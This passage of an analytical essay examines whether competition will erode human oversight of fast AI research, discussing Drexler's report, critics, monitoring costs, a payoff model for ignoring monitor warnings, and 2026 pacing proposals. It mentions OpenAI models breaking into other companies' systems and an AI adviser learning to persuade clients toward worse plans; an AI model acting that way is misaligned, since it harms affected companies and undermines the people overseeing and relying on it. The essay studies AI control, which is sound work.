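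Drexler doesn't promise that the checks will be ready in time, and he grants at the end of section 23 that the potential for safer development "by no means assures the desired outcome". If capabilities get ahead of the checks, a laboratory can still hold back its research until the checks catch up, as OpenAI did with its largest planned training run in August.

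## Competitive pressure to remove people

A laboratory that holds back its research falls behind rivals that continue theirs. If Drexler is right that human oversight need not slow AI improvement, developers would have no need to remove people to save time. Whether they would keep people involved depends on whether removing them brings other competitive advantages.

### Why Drexler expects people to keep the big decisions

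In section 27 of his report, Drexler separates tactical decisions from strategic ones. A defensive missile must launch within seconds and a trading program has even less time, so anyone who insisted on approving each action would lose. He expects competition to push people to leave such decisions to AI. Strategic decisions have higher stakes and allow more time, and it is often unclear what would count as a good result, so quality matters more than speed. A system that can decide well can also suggest good options, so people can benefit from its abilities and still make the decision themselves.

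Drexler argues that a strategy can include rapid responses that people have approved in advance, for use when events might move too fast for them to deliberate. American planners, for example, have revised their nuclear strategy over decades, yet it provides for a very quick counterstrike. A leader short of time could also choose from a list of options by gut feeling, which does little harm if all the options are excellent. Drexler concludes that senior people will keep their authority unless someone more powerful takes it from them.

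AI research involves both tactical and strategic decisions. Stopping a runaway training run is tactical, and OpenAI made its halts faster and more automatic after its September breach. Deciding when to resume is strategic, and people at OpenAI spent days on that decision. Letting machines make the fast decision strengthened human oversight in this case.

A menu of options leaves people in charge only if the adviser hasn't designed it to steer them. Drexler addresses this problem in section 25. Suppose an AI adviser is scored on the results its client achieves. Plan A would be worth 10 to the client, who has a 50% chance of accepting it, and plan B would be worth 7, with a 90% chance. The expected value is 5 for A and 6.3 for B, so the adviser recommends the worse plan, and it can raise its score further by learning to persuade. Drexler would instead score each plan by its value if the client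 adopts it. Plan A then scores 10 and plan B scores 7, and persuading the client doesn't raise the adviser's score.

Drexler concedes, though, that competition can undo this remedy. If developers measure success by demand for their advisers, appealing advice will outcompete useful advice, much as false news can outcompete true news. The people in charge could then keep their authority but use it to choose among bad options.

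The blogger Scott Alexander (2019), in *Book Review*, doubted that people would keep even that role. He pictured a system that hands its plans to a person, who looks them over and makes paperclips 10% more effectively. He thought an agent that acted on its own plans would do better, so he expected pressure to build one eventually. Drexler disagreed, and Alexander wrote that he didn't understand why. Much of the answer is in Section 27. Checking a strategy takes little time compared with carrying it out, and the check is worth having, but only while the person can still improve the plan or catch its mistakes.

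### The redundant chief executive

Ngo doubted that people would continue to contribute anything useful. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, he imagined a chief executive who can't improve on one AI's strategic advice or on how another AI carries it out, so the company no longer has a reason to employ her. The company's narrow systems then merge into one that makes decisions and acts on them, perhaps with an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agreed this was dangerous and thought it more relevant than other threats, so Drexler evidently didn't regard section 27 as a guarantee.

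Shah agreed with Ngo about decisions that need quick reactions, such as those in surgery or combat. For strategic decisions, he weakly expected people to stay involved at least until AI had helped cure cancer and end global poverty. He compared their role to following Google Maps while checking that it hasn't chosen a closed road. He raised the objection that companies run by AI would outcompete the rest, but thought it mattered little because the AI adviser would do most of the thinking and the person would only have to check that the result made sense.

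Ngo answered that being "in the loop" in this sense was irrelevant, because the AI would act on its own while a person stood ready to stop it. He compared the AI's role to that of today's chief executives and people's role to that of boards of directors. Shah said he had lost sight of the original disagreement. But he argued that people have significant control over chief executives, compared with what they might have over a superintelligent agent pursuing a long-term goal. He agreed that an AI chief executive would be risky.

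Ngo's person with the stop button is a monitor in Drexler's terms, and Shah is right that a monitor's control can be worth something. How much it is worth depends on conditions like those that let a board dismiss a chief executive. The board sees audited accounts and can hire a replacement. Someone monitoring AI research likewise needs reports she can trust and some way for the work to continue after she stops a system. She also has to be willing to stop a system that is putting her company ahead, and boards are seldom eager to dismiss a chief executive who is beating the competition.

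Ngo also argued that a collection of services improves itself only as far as people tell it to, and people are "cautious and slow", whereas an agent with its own long-term goals wouldn't wait for instructions. Shah doubted that the effect was large. He wrote that people are confident that current AI research isn't dangerous, so they aren't cautious about it, and they could feel the same about the building blocks in Drexler's model. He conceded, though, that the point made him expect agents to improve themselves faster.

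Shah's answer poses a difficulty for Drexler's claim because it implies that people guide research quickly while they believe it is safe, and more slowly once they begin to worry. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 fit that pattern. A developer that worried less than its rivals would then gain an advantage, even if all of them kept people in the same roles.

### What competition would remove

Competition could push a developer to end human participation in research, stop monitoring it, or continue after a warning. Drexler accepts the loss of participation because having people approve every step would greatly slow fast research.

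Laboratories in a close race have a reason to drop monitoring because it uses computing power. OpenAI's monitoring uses about 20% as much as the activity it covers. If a laboratory monitored everything at that rate on a fixed stock of machines, 1/1.2, or 83%, of its computing power would be left for research. Losing a sixth would be a disadvantage, though a much smaller one than approving every step. If monitoring used no computing power, the pressure to drop it would be weak, because a company would save only a few salaries and run a greater risk of an accident.

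Monitoring also depends on having something people can read. In the discussion of Drexler's report, Wei Dai imagined someone rushing to build a general agent by taking a strategic planning system, removing the part that makes its plans suitable for people, and optimising it to write plans for machines. People could still monitor such a system, but they would understand less of what they saw.

Competitive pressure to ignore a warning is a harder problem, and Drexler doesn't address it in section 24. He treats monitoring as making intervention possible, but doesn't consider what a developer loses by intervening while a rival carries on.

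Suppose two developers, A and B, are level in a market worth 100. If they stay level, each gets 50. If one falls a month behind, it gets 20 and the other gets 80. A's monitors find a possible fault that would take a month to investigate, and they put the chance that it is real at one in five. If it is real and A carries on, the resulting accident will cost A 100. A's expected results are:

- 20 if it halts
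- 50 − (0.2 × 100) = 30 if it carries on

So A does better by carrying on, as it would after any warning less than 30% likely to be real. Its monitors raised the warning without slowing the research. But halting would not reduce the two developers' combined payoff, because B would gain the 30 that A gives up. A's calculation also leaves out harm to others, such as a company whose systems the model breaks into. If B had to halt as well, the two would stay level and A would get 50 by halting, so A would no longer do better by ignoring the warning.

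Fast research makes the problem worse. If A halts for a month, it loses fewer than four research cycles when each takes eight days, but 375 when each takes 0.08 days. Drexler wants to leave recursive improvement at full speed, so developers would have to give up more research to act on what monitors find. They may also have less reason to use monitors at all, because a developer that expects to carry on regardless has little use for warnings that might leak or turn up later in court.

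OpenAI did halt training, which shows that a developer under commercial pressure can still stop. According to the Chinese business journalist 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, investors were disappointed that OpenAI's revenue had grown only 18% between the first and second quarters, to $6.7 billion. Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was more than $11.5 billion. But by the time OpenAI halted, its models had already broken into other companies' systems, which was a very strong warning. 刘 leaves open whether a leading developer would delay training over a risk that nobody has fully measured.

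Drexler suggests elsewhere in the report that if safety need not greatly impede development, unsafe development is best seen as the work of bad actors. Developer A isn't a bad actor in the usual sense, since it employs monitors and weighs what they tell it. It continues because stopping would put it behind its competitors.

Peter McCluskey, who reviewed the report in 2019, was more worried about who would develop powerful AI first than about delays from human checking, which he considered mostly tolerable. He guessed that in a cancer research programme they might put off a cure by hours or months, and that most people would accept that. But he thought much depended on relatively responsible organisations developing these services well before anyone else had equally powerful AI, and he called this one of the weakest parts of Drexler's analysis. Drexler had estimated that existing supercomputers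 had roughly the raw computing power of a human brain, which suggested to McCluskey that many groups might be able to build powerful AI. If it needed expensive hardware, he would have been more confident that large, cautious institutions would lead.

The leading developers in 2026 are large companies with enormous computing bills, which answers part of McCluskey's worry. But they are also racing one another, so a responsible company can still be in A's position.

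### Losing influence without being removed

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, January 2025) argues that people may also lose control without anyone deciding to remove them. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over the work, that need weakens, and so does people's influence. People may keep formal powers such as voting and consumer choice, but these count for less as AI shapes more of the economy, culture and politics. Each replacement can make sense on its own, no AI system has to seize power, and losses in one area can speed up losses in another. The argument is theoretical, and it is strongest for a future in which AI can replace people in almost all work.

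In a laboratory, the argument casts doubt on Drexler's willingness to give up human participation. Researchers who write the code and run the experiments can resign, refuse a task or warn the public, and the laboratory has to take their objections seriously because it needs them. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that OpenAI became more cautious in September after resignations and public warnings from former researchers, as well as security disclosures. It's impossible to say how much the resignations contributed. But a monitor outside a fully automated loop would have less leverage, because the research could continue without her.

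OpenAI's stated aim is closer to having people participate in AI improvement than Drexler's model requires. *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, which OpenAI published in September, lists as one of the company's main goals building an automated AI researcher while finding ways for people "to remain part of the self-improvement loop". If being part of the loop means acting inside it, this could slow improvement, and a rival could gain by avoiding the delay.

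### Agreements to slow down together

In the example of A and B, the danger comes from halting alone, so agreeing to halt together might remove it. In September 2026, the heads of two AI companies began to say something similar. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom, and called for slower progress so that risk prevention could keep up. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals.

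On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a more definite proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Laboratories would agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. OpenAI argues that cautious laboratories need shared rules to avoid falling behind, and says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". Drexler may be right that monitoring is compatible with fast research, but OpenAI found that acting on an alarm slowed its work.

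The proposed metric is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that gave each correct next token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of eight, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely continuations. A lower perplexity means better predictions. Researchers often report the same information as loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity.

Jared Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's loss figures, offered to work on shared measures, and wrote that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". That wording is compatible with Drexler's arrangement. But Kaplan sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss, which a complete scheme would have to make up for.

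Kaplan notes that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. It is measured after pretraining, when the model has learned from text but hasn't yet practised tasks. A developer that had reached the limit on loss could keep improving its model through reinforcement learning, so limiting loss alone could push developers towards training in which models learn to act.

A good limit would still help A. If B reached the limit and had to wait there, A could investigate its own fault and then catch up, losing some time but not its place in the market. Until B reached the limit, however, it could carry on while A investigated, so the old incentive would remain. Much also depends on whether A trusts B to stop. Constantin notes that OpenAI's post doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. Some of the readers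 刘 cites complained that outsiders can't tell a pause for safety from a training run that went badly. If they're right, checking compliance won't be easy.

Amodei published his own plan on the same day as OpenAI's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the risk of losing control depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". His proposals would make holding back more of a requirement. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that Amodei wants the law to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model may help improve the next. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait and is delaying pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks.

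The wait delays the research loop, though only once per model. With a 14-day wait, a laboratory could put at most 26 successive models to work on their successors in a year. The limit would be six with a 60-day wait and four with a 90-day wait. The older model can keep working during the wait, so research slows but doesn't stop. Anthropic's voluntary rule would hardly matter at the pace of past model releases, but it would start to slow research if each model could build a better one within days, which is the situation in which Drexler hoped to avoid delay altogether.

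These plans also leave open who should enforce them. David Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei about the race to the bottom but questions whether the industry should police itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slower one. A uniform waiting period tends to preserve the leader's position, while a ceiling lets others catch up. Companies could therefore disagree about the form of a limit even if they all wanted one. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that OpenAI would soon find out how hard it is to get all the leading developers to agree.

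Competition between countries may be even harder to restrain, because an American law that could make A and B wait for each other could not bind a Chinese developer. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and that the American lead over China is much shorter than that. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.
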